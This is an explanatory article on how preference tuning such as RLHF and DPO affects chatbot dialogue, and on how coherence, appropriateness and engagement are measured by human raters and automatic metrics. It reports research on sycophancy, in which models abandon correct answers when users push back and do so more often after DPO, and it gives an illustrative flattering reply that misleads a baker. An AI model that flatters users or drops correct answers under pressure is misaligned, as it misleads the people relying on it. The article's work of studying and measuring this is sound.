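# Do preference-tuned chat models converse better? Measuring coherence, appropriateness and engagement

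## What preference tuning is and what "better dialogue" can mean

Preference tuning trains a chat model on judgements of which of two or more responses is better. It usually comes late in training, once the model can already write fluent text and answer questions. Developers use it for qualities that a program can't check against an answer key, such as whether a joke suited the moment. It also helps that most people can pick the better of two replies more easily than they can write a good one. Developers often report that preference tuning makes a model's dialogue more coherent, better suited to its context and more engaging. Each of these terms can mean several things, and the evidence ranges from paid raters' scores to counts of returning users, so readers need to know how a report defines and measures them to tell what it has shown.

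### From pre-training to preference pairs

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. The model can then continue a passage, but it has not been trained specifically to answer people and may respond to a question by writing more questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers address this by training the model to reproduce example responses to prompts. This produces a usable chatbot, which is the natural baseline for any claim that preference tuning helped.

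OpenAI's InstructGPT models made the next step famous. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who wrote example responses for SFT and then ranked alternative outputs from the model on about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a number, how much the contractors would like the response. During reinforcement learning, the chat model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and training shifted the chat model towards higher-scoring responses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It normally includes a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model, because the reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data.

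Getting from "A beat B" to a number takes a statistical assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives every response a hidden score r and supposes that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training a reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. A reward model can therefore learn from such data that one reply is better than another, but not whether both are poor.

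This model does not obviously suit conversation. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that it comes from ranking players in games, and that preference datasets compare each response with very few others, though they also give a theoretical justification for using it. Nathan Lambert objects more broadly, in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, that people's preferences shift with context and framing, and that a reward model reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste to one number.

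### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning against a reward model is fiddly, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model on the pairs themselves, with this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here, x is the conversation so far, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write y after x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. Each ratio measures how much more likely a response has become since tuning began. β is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the reference. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

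The RLHF objective is to maximize reward minus β times the divergence from the reference. Its exact solution is the reference's probability for each response multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward r gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing that term would require summing over every possible response. But Bradley-Terry depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels, leaving the DPO loss.

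At the first step π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* that a large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one lets it over-optimise. He also notes that because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster. He concludes that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineering resources for methods that can achieve better results.

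The term "preference" has also become looser. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a chat model trained with SFT on about 2.15 million prompts, DPO on about 260,000, and then reinforcement learning. None of the preference signals it lists is a person's choice between two replies. In roughly half the pairs, the response from a large model (Qwen3 32B) is labelled "preferred" and the response from a tiny one (Qwen3 0.6B) is labelled "rejected". GPT-4.1 judged the responses in most of the other pairs. Only 10,000 pairs involve multi-turn conversations, and the two conversations in each pair differ only in the last turn.

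This contrast sounds crude, but it helps. In an experiment on the reasoning version of the model, further SFT on the large model's responses lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO that preferred those same responses over the tiny model's raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. The benchmarks mostly test mathematics, code and knowledge, so these results are evidence that the method works but tell us little about conversation.

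### One message, five replies

Suppose a user writes: "My sourdough came out flat again. I left it to rise for twelve hours in a warm kitchen. Should I leave it longer next time?" The dough probably rose for too long. Here are some replies a chatbot might give.

- "No. Twelve hours is probably too long in a warm kitchen. Try less."
- "Sourdough people are the best people! If you could eat bread in any city in the world tonight, where would you go?"
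- "You clearly have a feel for this, and your instinct is right. Give it a few more hours and it will rise beautifully."
- "Twelve hours is too long for a warm kitchen, so next time try sixteen."
- "Shorter, I think. Dough that rises too long goes slack and collapses in the oven. Was yours sticky when you shaped it?"

Coherence is how well the parts of a response or conversation fit together, without contradictions or unexplained jumps. It is separate from fluency, which is whether the sentences read as well-formed language. The sixteen-hours reply has perfect grammar but is incoherent. Contextual appropriateness is how well a reply fits what came before and what the user wants at that point. The bread-in-any-city reply makes sense on its own but ignores the question. Engagement is how well the conversation holds the user's interest. The bread-in-any-city reply might still be engaging, while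 the curt "Try less" is coherent and appropriate but unengaging.

Helpfulness is whether the reply gets the user closer to the goal, which here is a better loaf. The curt reply helps, while the flattering one does harm. Satisfaction is the user's own judgment of the reply, and the flattering reply might get the highest rating at the time. An overall preference combines all these qualities into a single choice. If someone picks the flattering reply over the curt one, the developer can't tell from that choice which quality decided it.

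Like flattery, giving up a correct answer when the user objects is a form of sycophancy, and it can be measured. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that all of them answered correctly, then pushed back with lines such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, although the training pairs contained no visible examples of this behavior. The large model that supplied many of the preferred responses was far more prone to it than the small model it was paired with, and the tendency carried over to Olmo 3. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. The effect seems to depend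 heavily on the source of the pairs, and in Tülu 3, an earlier open model, the official DPO stage slightly lowered the rate.

Researchers have not used these words consistently. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) reviewed 20 chatbot papers and found 21 differently named qualities, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. One paper used "coherence" to mean that a response was relevant to the input, while another applied it to the whole dialogue. Finch and Choi compared the definitions and reduced the list to eight qualities. They grouped coherence, appropriateness, logic and sensibleness under "relevance", and kept a separate "consistency" for contradictions. Under this scheme, the bread-in-any-city reply and the sixteen-hours reply fail on different qualities, but a paper reporting "coherence" might mean either one.

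Participants from outside the field in *What Makes a Good Conversation? Challenges in Designing Truly Conversational Agents* (2019) described good conversation in terms of common ground, active listening and humour. Their priorities changed with the purpose of the conversation and who they were talking to.

### Choices in every evaluation

Judges can rate single replies or whole dialogues. Single replies are easier to assess, but some faults only show over a whole dialogue. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) reports on six-turn chats between crowdworkers and 28 versions of a chatbot. It found that the baseline's worst fault was repeating itself from one turn to the next, which a rater who saw only one reply could not have noticed.

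A related choice is whether to evaluate systems on a fixed transcript or in a live conversation. With a fixed transcript, the system usually adds one reply to a dialogue between other people, so every system gets the same context and their replies can be compared directly. However, this doesn't test how a system follows up on its own earlier remarks. A live conversation does, but every conversation is different, which makes systems harder to compare. Of the 20 papers that Finch and Choi surveyed, 16 used fixed excerpts and two had people talk to the system and then rate it.

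The judge may be the participant who held the conversation or an observer who reads or hears it later. The participant knows what they wanted from the exchange, but an observer can be more detached and can assess many systems in an afternoon. An observer who bakes would recognize the sourdough reply as flattery, while the person who asked might not.

Raters can either score each dialogue, say from 1 to 5, or choose between two. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues for pairwise comparison because scoring requires raters to keep the same standard from one dialogue to the next. However, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tried five methods in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* and found no clear winner. Pairwise results are usually reported as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model, which depends on how ties are counted.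 If model A wins 45 comparisons out of 100, loses 25 and ties 30, its win rate is 45% with ties counted as non-wins, 60% with each tie counted as half a win, and 64% with ties excluded.

### Agreement, correlation and validity

If two raters cannot agree on which replies are good, their average means little. Raw agreement flatters them, though, because two people who both say "good" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

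kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, two raters might judge 100 replies, both calling 60 good and 20 bad. They disagree on the other 20, with each rater calling ten of those good. They therefore agree on 80% of replies, and each says "good" 70% of the time. If they had answered independently at those rates, both would have said "good" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of replies and "bad" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. If both raters had said "good" 90% of the time, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero.

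For comparison, See and colleagues discarded low-quality crowdworkers and reported an average kappa of 0.6 when the rest chose the more interesting of two conversations. That is respectable agreement, but it is far from consensus even with the low-quality workers removed.

Automatic scores can mislead in the same way. In *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict whether annotators would find a chatbot's response interesting. The model was right 83% of the time, but annotators had said "yes" to only 16% of responses, so a program that always answered "no" would have done about as well.

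Researchers more often validate an automatic score, or a model judge (a language model that scores responses in place of a person), by its correlation with human ratings. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that the score tends to rise with the ratings. Correlation is a demanding test when it is calculated across hundreds of replies, but across four chatbots even 0.9 could easily be luck. Correlation also reflects any flaws in the ratings, so if raters favour long answers, a plain word count will correlate with their ratings of quality.

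That last problem is one of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the quality it is named after rather than something that merely accompanies it. Length is a persistent concern in preference tuning. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert shows how two Tülu 3 models answer the same question, one trained with SFT alone and the other with DPO as well. The information is similar, but the DPO answer is longer and full of numbered points and bold headings. A rater who prefers it may be rewarding its clarity or only its length. Concerned about this, the Olmo 3 developers dropped chat pairs whose two responses differed by more than 100 tokens.

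Engagement is harder to define. Yi and colleagues measured it with two yes-or-no questions, whether the response was interesting and whether the annotator wanted to continue the conversation. Annotators said "yes" to the first for 16% of responses and to the second for 71%. Two measures of the same quality should probably agree more closely. The instructions explain part of the gap, since a response could earn a "yes" on continuing just by asking about the current subject. See and colleagues also found that ratings depended on how often their chatbot asked questions. It was rated most engaging when about 66% of its utterances contained a question, but rated the best listener at 49%.

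*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) is the closest thing to a direct test. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots and rated each conversation, and outside workers then judged the same conversations by several methods. The researchers checked whether each measure predicted the students' quality ratings and whether it added anything the other measures had missed. Whole-dialogue scores did poorly on the second check. Scores for qualities such as consistency, relevance and engagingness overlapped heavily, probably because workers who liked a conversation scored it higher on everything. Simple labels on individual turns, such as whether the bot contradicted itself, were more distinct and explained more of the students' ratings. If a report says that tuning raised coherence, relevance and engagement, all measured on whole-dialogue scales, the three gains may therefore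 amount to a single finding.

### The parts of the claim

The claim that preference tuning improves dialogue leaves out most of what a reader needs to check it, including the baseline. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, to those of GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time, and to those of the SFT baseline about 73% of the time. Only the comparison with the SFT baseline isolates what the preference stage added.

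The measured effect of preference tuning also depends on which quality is tested. Between SFT and DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model rose from 21.8 to 43.3 on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares answers with a correction for length. It rose only from 81.7 to 82.0 on IFEval, where code checks whether an answer obeyed explicit instructions. Its score on one mathematics test rose from 65.1 to 79.6, so the improvement was not only in style. Improving one quality can also worsen another. When See and colleagues made a chatbot's replies more specific, raters found it more engaging but said it made less sense.

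Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned their models to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to human values at large. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests the preference extends beyond the people who trained the model, but they were still hired labellers rather than customers. Only 8.4% of the prompts in the reward model's data were chat, while nearly half asked the model to generate text. A win rate on that mixture is therefore decent evidence of how well a model writes on request, but rather weak evidence of how well it converses.

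Reports most often leave out duration. See and colleagues stopped their conversations after six turns, and the students in the study by Finch and colleagues exchanged about 30 messages. Neither is long enough to find out whether a user tires of a chatbot's manner or comes to rely on its advice. The sourdough baker who liked being told to wait a few more hours may judge that advice differently after seeing how the next loaf turns out.

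## Asking people to rate a conversation: participants against observers

Most of the human judgements behind preference tuning come from observers. The contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT, for example, were mostly reading replies to other people's requests. This matters only if observers and users judge conversations differently, which researchers can check by having both rate the same conversations. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, using conversations with the 2024 chat models GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

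Thirty-nine crowdworkers held 314 text conversations with chatbots, each about 20 messages long. In half of these, the empathetic setting, the worker described an emotional experience and the chatbot played a sympathetic listener. In the other half, the knowledge setting, the worker explored an assigned topic, such as the piano, and the chatbot drew on retrieved facts. Some prompts instructed the chatbot to match the worker's speaking style, some instructed it to differ, and some didn't mention style. All of them called for very short replies, which these models don't usually give.

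After each conversation, the worker answered four questions on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The preference question was "Was the dialogue preferable for you?" and the style question was "Was the system's speaking style similar to yours?" The worker also rated how consistent the chatbot's information was, and either how well it understood the worker's feelings (empathetic setting) or how engaging the conversation was (knowledge setting). For 96 of the conversations, three observers answered the same questions from the transcript and were told to imagine themselves as the user. The researchers averaged the three observers' scores.

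### What changed when observers rated

Users liked conversations more when they thought the chatbot talked like them, with a correlation of 0.75 in the empathetic setting and 0.67 in the knowledge setting. The relationship disappeared when observers judged the style instead.

| Correlation between | Empathetic | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| User's preference and user's style rating | 0.75 | 0.67 |
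| User's preference and observers' style rating | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| User's style rating and observers' style rating | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| User's preference and observers' preference | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| User's preference and observers' consistency rating | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Of the correlations that involve observers, only the 0.35 and the 0.47 differ from zero by the usual statistical test. (The paper's discussion gives 0.28 rather than 0.19 for the second row, but 0.28 is the correlation between observers' preference and users' style ratings.)

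Participants and observers can rate the same conversation very differently. One user, excited about moving out west, gave the conversation 1 out of 5 for both preference and style, while the observers' averages were 3.67 for both. Another user had planned to do their taxes a couple of days before the deadline, and the chatbot replied, "Ah, cutting it close, huh?" The user rated the similarity in style at 2, and the observers gave it 4, 4 and 5. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed having to adapt to a casual chatbot, whereas the observers noticed that the two ended up sounding alike. Alternatively, the user may have been annoyed that the chatbot misread them and marked it down on everything.

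A general liking for the conversation could also have contributed to the two high correlations, since the same person gave both ratings within a minute or so. The style prompts could have tested this, but they hardly worked. In the empathetic setting, users rated GPT-4o's similarity at 3.59 when it was prompted to match their style and 3.60 when it was prompted to differ. We therefore can't tell from the data whether people like chatbots that talk like them or whether liking a chatbot makes them feel that it does.

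The near-zero correlations have a dull explanation too, which is that the observers didn't agree with each other. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but handles more than two raters and graded scales. For style it was −0.07 in the empathetic setting and 0.09 in the knowledge setting, so the observers agreed about as well as chance. For preference it was 0.20 and 0.11. Ratings this noisy can't correlate strongly with anything, and a standard formula gives a rough idea of the limit. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

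R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and the average can't be expected to correlate with another measure by more than the square root of R. Taking alpha as r, three observers' preference ratings have a ceiling of about 0.65 in the empathetic setting and 0.52 in the knowledge setting. Against a ceiling of 0.52, the observed 0.35 is fairly good. The 0.14 in the empathetic setting is harder to put down to noise, but with only 50 conversations the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.40.

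A study that used only these observers would have concluded that similarity of style has little to do with whether users like a conversation, and could not have discovered that users disagreed. Observers did better on consistency. In the knowledge setting, their consistency ratings predicted users' preference better than their guesses about what the user would prefer. Observer-only studies are probably more reliable when they report that a chatbot contradicted itself less than when they report that people enjoyed talking to it.

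These findings are relevant to deciding whose ratings to trust when a developer reports that preference tuning improved a chatbot. They don't show whether tuning helped, because both chatbots had already been tuned.

### Does taking part make the difference?

Earlier evidence pointed the same way. Finch and Choi took 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which members of the public talk to university chatbots, and one of the two researchers rated them again. Kappa between this expert and the original users was 0.13 on the five-point scale and 0.22 when they reduced the scale to low and high. The expert was also harsher, giving top marks to three conversations, compared with 20 for the users. But with only one expert, it's impossible to separate the effect of being an observer from that person's own rating habits.

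In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) compared ratings of the same conversations by the students who held them, other students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers. On overall quality, alpha was 0.23 between the participants and the crowdworkers, 0.28 between the participants and the other students, and 0.27 between the crowdworkers and the other students, none of whom had taken part. For engagingness, the three figures were 0.24, 0.19 and 0.16. Observers from different groups disagreed with each other about as much as they disagreed with participants, so much of the gap that Numaya and colleagues found may be ordinary disagreement between people.

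Groups of raters agree more closely when comparing chatbots than when comparing individual conversations. On the 1-to-5 scales, the measured gap between two chatbots seldom differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations from one group to another, except among the developers, who saw larger gaps than the other groups. These comparisons are imprecise because there were only three developers and eight outside students. Finch and colleagues also cite an Alexa Prize analysis in which users' average ratings of 15 chatbots correlated at 0.93 with ratings by Amazon employees.

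Observers may therefore be good enough at ranking chatbots but poor at identifying which conversations users liked. An evaluation usually needs only the ranking. Errors about individual conversations matter more for preference tuning, because each training pair is a judgement of one particular response.

### Narrower questions

A score from 1 to 5 leaves each rater to decide what deserves a 4. In 2019, Yi and colleagues found that asking annotators directly about coherence and engagement was slow, and that yes-or-no questions were much faster. They used two questions for engagement and two for coherence, which were whether the response was comprehensible and whether it was on topic. Annotators answered these for every chatbot response in more than 15,000 Alexa Prize conversations. They judged 80% of responses comprehensible but only 45% on topic, so researchers who use simple questions still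 have to decide what coherence means, though readers can at least see what they decided.

Finch and colleagues tested ABC-Eval, a method of labelling behaviours turn by turn, on the students' 400 conversations. Raters answer 16 yes-or-no questions about each chatbot turn, such as whether it contradicts something the chatbot said earlier, ignores the user or misreads someone's emotions. Before starting on a set of questions, raters label three practice conversations and see explanations of their mistakes. Those who still make too many mistakes on the third can't continue.

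In the pilots, raters agreed more when they had fewer labels to consider at once. Alpha was 0.18 when they had to keep four to nine labels in mind, and it rose to 0.49 after the researchers split the work into tasks with one to four labels each. The second pilot had more graduate students, which explains some of the rise, but among graduate students alone alpha still went from 0.39 to 0.50. In the main study, a second rater labelled 100 of the conversations, and agreement was higher for most of the behaviour labels than for scores or comparisons.

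Lapses of common sense, which outside workers labelled in 15–20% of responses, were among the strongest predictors of the participants' own ratings of quality, while displays of factual knowledge predicted little. It seems observers can tell researchers a good deal about a user's experience if they report what the chatbot did rather than guess how the user felt. However, the final set of labels took a median of 15 minutes per conversation, compared with under three minutes for a set of whole-dialogue scores.

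Those four chatbots are now old, and newer models make fewer blatant mistakes for raters to mark. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Professional scriptwriters wrote conversations on everyday tasks such as choosing a phone, and each model supplied a next line at every turn. Five observers compared the model's line with the writer's, without knowing which was which, and judged whether the model's was a reasonable continuation. The ratings passed a basic check, since reworded versions of the writer's line scored highest and random lines lowest.

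In a pilot, Subasic and colleagues also asked raters which of two replies was more reasonable. Raters struggled when both made sense, and the researchers concluded that forcing a choice added noise, so they kept the yes-or-no question. This is a problem for preference tuning, which depends on such choices. As models improve, more pairs will contain two sensible replies, and raters will have to choose on other grounds, such as length or tone.

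### Single ratings and side-by-side choices

The way raters compare models can change the result as much as the wording of the question. Smith and colleagues ran their five methods on BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook's AI lab, in conversations where each side spoke six times. They compared the 2.7-billion-parameter version with three related models: the same model without a rule that forced longer replies, a much smaller model, and one not fine-tuned on dialogue. The table shows how often the full version won on the preference question.

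| Method | Against shorter replies | Against smaller model | Against no dialogue fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses between two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Observer chooses between two conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Observer chooses between two conversations a model had with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Participant marks each reply from one model | 55% | 59% | 64% |
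| Participant scores a whole conversation with one model | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Participants choosing turn by turn were best at spotting the model without dialogue fine-tuning, whose replies often made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues think such replies are obvious to someone who has just written a message and is waiting for an answer, but easier to miss in a finished transcript. When asked which speaker sounded more human, participants favoured the fine-tuned model 93% of the time, as they did when asked which they preferred. Observers who compared transcripts of the models' conversations with people chose it as the more human only 54% of the time. Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. For the turn-by-turn methods, the researchers left out the opening turns and counted a conversation as a win for whichever model won more of the remaining turns. The 93% for preference falls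 to 82% if each reply is counted separately.

Length had a large effect only when raters saw two models side by side. Longer replies won 74–82% of those comparisons, but 55–58% when raters saw one model at a time. Raters often mentioned detail and information in their written reasons, so they may have had good reason to prefer longer replies. But the side-by-side format used to collect preference data makes length most conspicuous, and a user who sees a single reply may care much less about it.

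### Noise and shared bias

Averaging ratings from several people makes up for some of this disagreement. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. About five observers rated each conversation on 18 qualities. The reliability of a single rater ranged from 0.12 for humanness to 0.30 for satisfaction, while the reliability of a five-rater average ranged from 0.41 to 0.69.

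By the formula given earlier, it would take about seven raters for satisfaction and 22 for humanness to reach 0.75, which Müller and colleagues treat as the threshold for good reliability. Hiring that many would be expensive but possible. Much of the disagreement also came from some raters being stricter than others. Under a statistical model that ignored this, the estimated reliability fell to zero for 17 of the 18 qualities, even though raters tended to agree on which conversations were better. Developers can deal with strictness by having the same people rate every system. Smith and colleagues took a similar precaution by running all four models at once, after finding that scores for single models depended heavily on the day they collected them.

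More raters don't help with an error that all of them share. A rating can be written as

rating = quality + shared bias + individual error

Averaging over k raters shrinks the typical individual error by a factor of √k but doesn't reduce any bias the raters share. Suppose every rater gives long replies an undeserved 0.3 points, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 1. With four raters, the average has a standard error of 0.5, and the bias is hard to see. With 400, the standard error is 0.05, and the bias looks like a real improvement in quality. Agreement statistics won't reveal the problem, because raters who all favour long replies agree with each other. A large preference dataset has the same weakness, because a reward model can average out careless choices across thousands of pairs but will still learn a bias that most of the raters share.

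Several of the effects in these studies look more like biases that raters share than random noise. Smith and colleagues found that the last few turns of a conversation had the most influence on its final score. The observers in the film study tended to let one general impression determine their scores for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system. Narrower questions can help with both problems, since a rater who marks each turn for contradictions has less need for an overall impression. To reduce the effect of length, a developer can compare replies of similar length.

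Reading a transcript instead of taking part may also bias observers in the same direction, if they consistently miss something that the user felt. Three observers per conversation are too few to tell. With 20, the reliability of the preference ratings in the empathetic setting would rise from about 0.43 to 0.83. If observers' averages then came much closer to users' ratings, the original gap was mostly noise, but if they stayed far apart, observers really do judge the conversations differently. Researchers can't average out the noise in users' ratings this way, because each conversation has only one user.

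## Automatic scores: dialogue metrics applied to the Pythia models

A team may want to compare dozens of versions of a model during development, and hiring enough people to average out their disagreements is too slow and expensive to do for each one. Developers therefore tend to use automatic scores until the end and only then collect human ratings, so the automatic scores often determine which version people rate.

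### From shared words to learned scores

BLEU, a machine translation metric from 2002, measures how many of a response's short word sequences also occur in a reference response written by a person. But a message can have many good replies, and some share few words with the reference. If the reference reply to the sourdough baker is "No. Twelve hours is probably too long in a warm kitchen. Try less.", the incoherent reply that recommends sixteen hours would score fairly well, because it shares "twelve hours is", "too long" and "a warm kitchen" with the reference. The reply that explains why dough collapses is probably the best of the five, but it shares little beyond "too long". More references would help, but nobody can collect enough to cover every sensible reply.

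*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 metrics with human ratings on ten datasets. Word-matching metrics worked better than their reputation suggests when the chatbots were weak. On one such dataset, METEOR, which is similar to BLEU but also matches synonyms, had a correlation of 0.34 with people's ratings of single replies, and only two learned metrics did better. On three datasets with replies from stronger models, BLEU's correlations were between −0.05 and 0.08. Word matching can detect replies full of irrelevant words but can't rank replies that all make sense.

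A learned metric is a model that scores a reply, often without comparing it to a reference reply. Human ratings are scarce, so researchers often train these metrics on ordinary conversations, using the actual next reply as a good example and a random reply from another conversation as a bad one. This training should teach a metric to penalize sudden changes of subject, but not necessarily contradictions.

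A metric for engagement needs different training data, because a relevant reply can still be dull. In *Predictive Engagement*, Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2020) took ratings of whole conversations from a chatbot competition and gave every reply the rating of its conversation. They rejected conversation length as a measure because repeated misunderstandings can also prolong a conversation. The ratings they assigned only roughly matched people's ratings of individual replies, with a correlation of 0.60 on a sample of 297 replies.

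*ENDEX* (2022) used Reddit reactions instead, such as upvotes and replies. The best version of its metric had a correlation of 0.29 with one set of human engagement ratings, while a rule that only checked whether a reply contained a question had a correlation of 0.32.

Most metrics in the comparison by Yeh and colleagues did best on the datasets their developers had used. GRADE, which models how one topic leads to another, had a correlation with human ratings of 0.57 on one such dataset and 0.12 on conversations from Twitter. Averages could be more trustworthy than individual scores, as with human observers. On conversations with 20 chatbots, FlowScore's correlation with human ratings was only 0.15 for single conversations but 0.91 for the chatbots' averages. GRADE's correlation for the same averages was −0.67, so it tended to give lower scores to the chatbots that people rated higher.

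### Five models and three metrics

Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) used newer metrics in *The Oracle Has Spoken* to measure how fine-tuning affects dialogue. They tested five open models from the Pythia family, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and no chat training. Pythia models were pre-trained on the same data in the same order, so they differ mainly in size. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 10,000 conversations from each of three datasets: Dolly and Open Assistant, which people wrote, and ShareGPT, which contains conversations with ChatGPT. They then compared responses to held-out prompts before and after this supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

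The first metric, UniEval, comes from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*. It is a language model that answers a yes-or-no question about a response, such as "Is this a coherent response given the dialogue history?" The score depends on the probabilities of the two answers:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. In the Pythia study, UniEval scored naturalness and understandability from the response alone. It scored coherence from the prompt and response, and groundedness from the response and any background passage that came with the prompt. It scored engagingness from all three texts.

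Zhong and colleagues had no large set of human ratings, so they made bad examples themselves. For naturalness, they repeated, deleted or shuffled words in a real reply. For coherence, they substituted a reply from another conversation. They never trained UniEval on understandability, and scored it by changing the word in the question.

UniEval's "coherence" is therefore closer to contextual appropriateness than to freedom from contradiction. One response from a fine-tuned 410-million-parameter model received a high coherence score despite including the claim that the keys of a grand piano are "closer apart" and so leave the fingers more space.

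The second metric, Themis, writes a short analysis of a response and then rates it from 1 to 5 on a quality that the user specifies. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) built it by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on texts with both human and GPT-4 ratings, then preference-tuning it. GPT-4 had assessed each text ten times, and the preference-tuning trained the model to prefer assessments that gave GPT-4's most common rating over ones that gave a different rating. Their version of the DPO loss requires a wider margin when the two ratings are further apart. Preference-tuning raised Themis's average correlation with human ratings on six benchmarks from 0.51 to 0.54. On Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations about interesting facts, its correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.53 for UniEval.

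For the third metric, Chen and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to rate four skills from 1 to 10. These were following conventions such as turn-taking, recognizing the user's intent, understanding how the speakers' remarks relate to each other ("rhetorical relations"), and keeping track of the things they mention ("reference resolution"). GPT-4 gave all four ratings in one line before explaining them. The prompt had room for only one question and one answer, so GPT-4 had very little evidence of whether an assistant keeps track of facts throughout a conversation. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to look for the style of an "attentive, courteous and empathetic customer support agent", so a curt but correct reply may have lost points.

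### What fine-tuning changed

The table gives the results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, averaged over the three datasets.

| Metric and scale | Quality | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval (0 to 1) | Naturalness | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| | Understandability | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| | Coherence | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| | Groundedness | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Themis (1 to 5) | Context maintenance | 1.30 | 4.33 |
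| | Interestingness | 1.67 | 3.78 |
| | Knowledge use | 1.52 | 4.22 |
| | Naturalness | 1.28 | 4.19 |
| GPT-4 (1 to 10) | Turn-taking | 1.82 | 7.25 |
| | Intent recognition | 1.75 | 7.56 |
| | Rhetorical relations | 1.96 | 6.67 |
| | Reference resolution | 1.56 | 7.09 |

The low starting scores make sense given what the untuned models wrote. Asked for a short essay on Buzz Aldrin's experience on the moon, the largest model wrote copy about how hard it is to write essays on Buzz Aldrin.

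Fine-tuning mattered far more than size. The 410-million-parameter model averaged 5.08 for turn-taking after SFT, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model, about 17 times as large, averaged 1.82 without it. Dialogue improved, but the models' average on standard benchmarks of general ability fell slightly.

UniEval and Themis rate the untuned model very differently on much the same quality. Its UniEval coherence score of 0.89 is close to the top of that scale, while its average of 1.30 for context maintenance on Themis is close to the bottom of that one.

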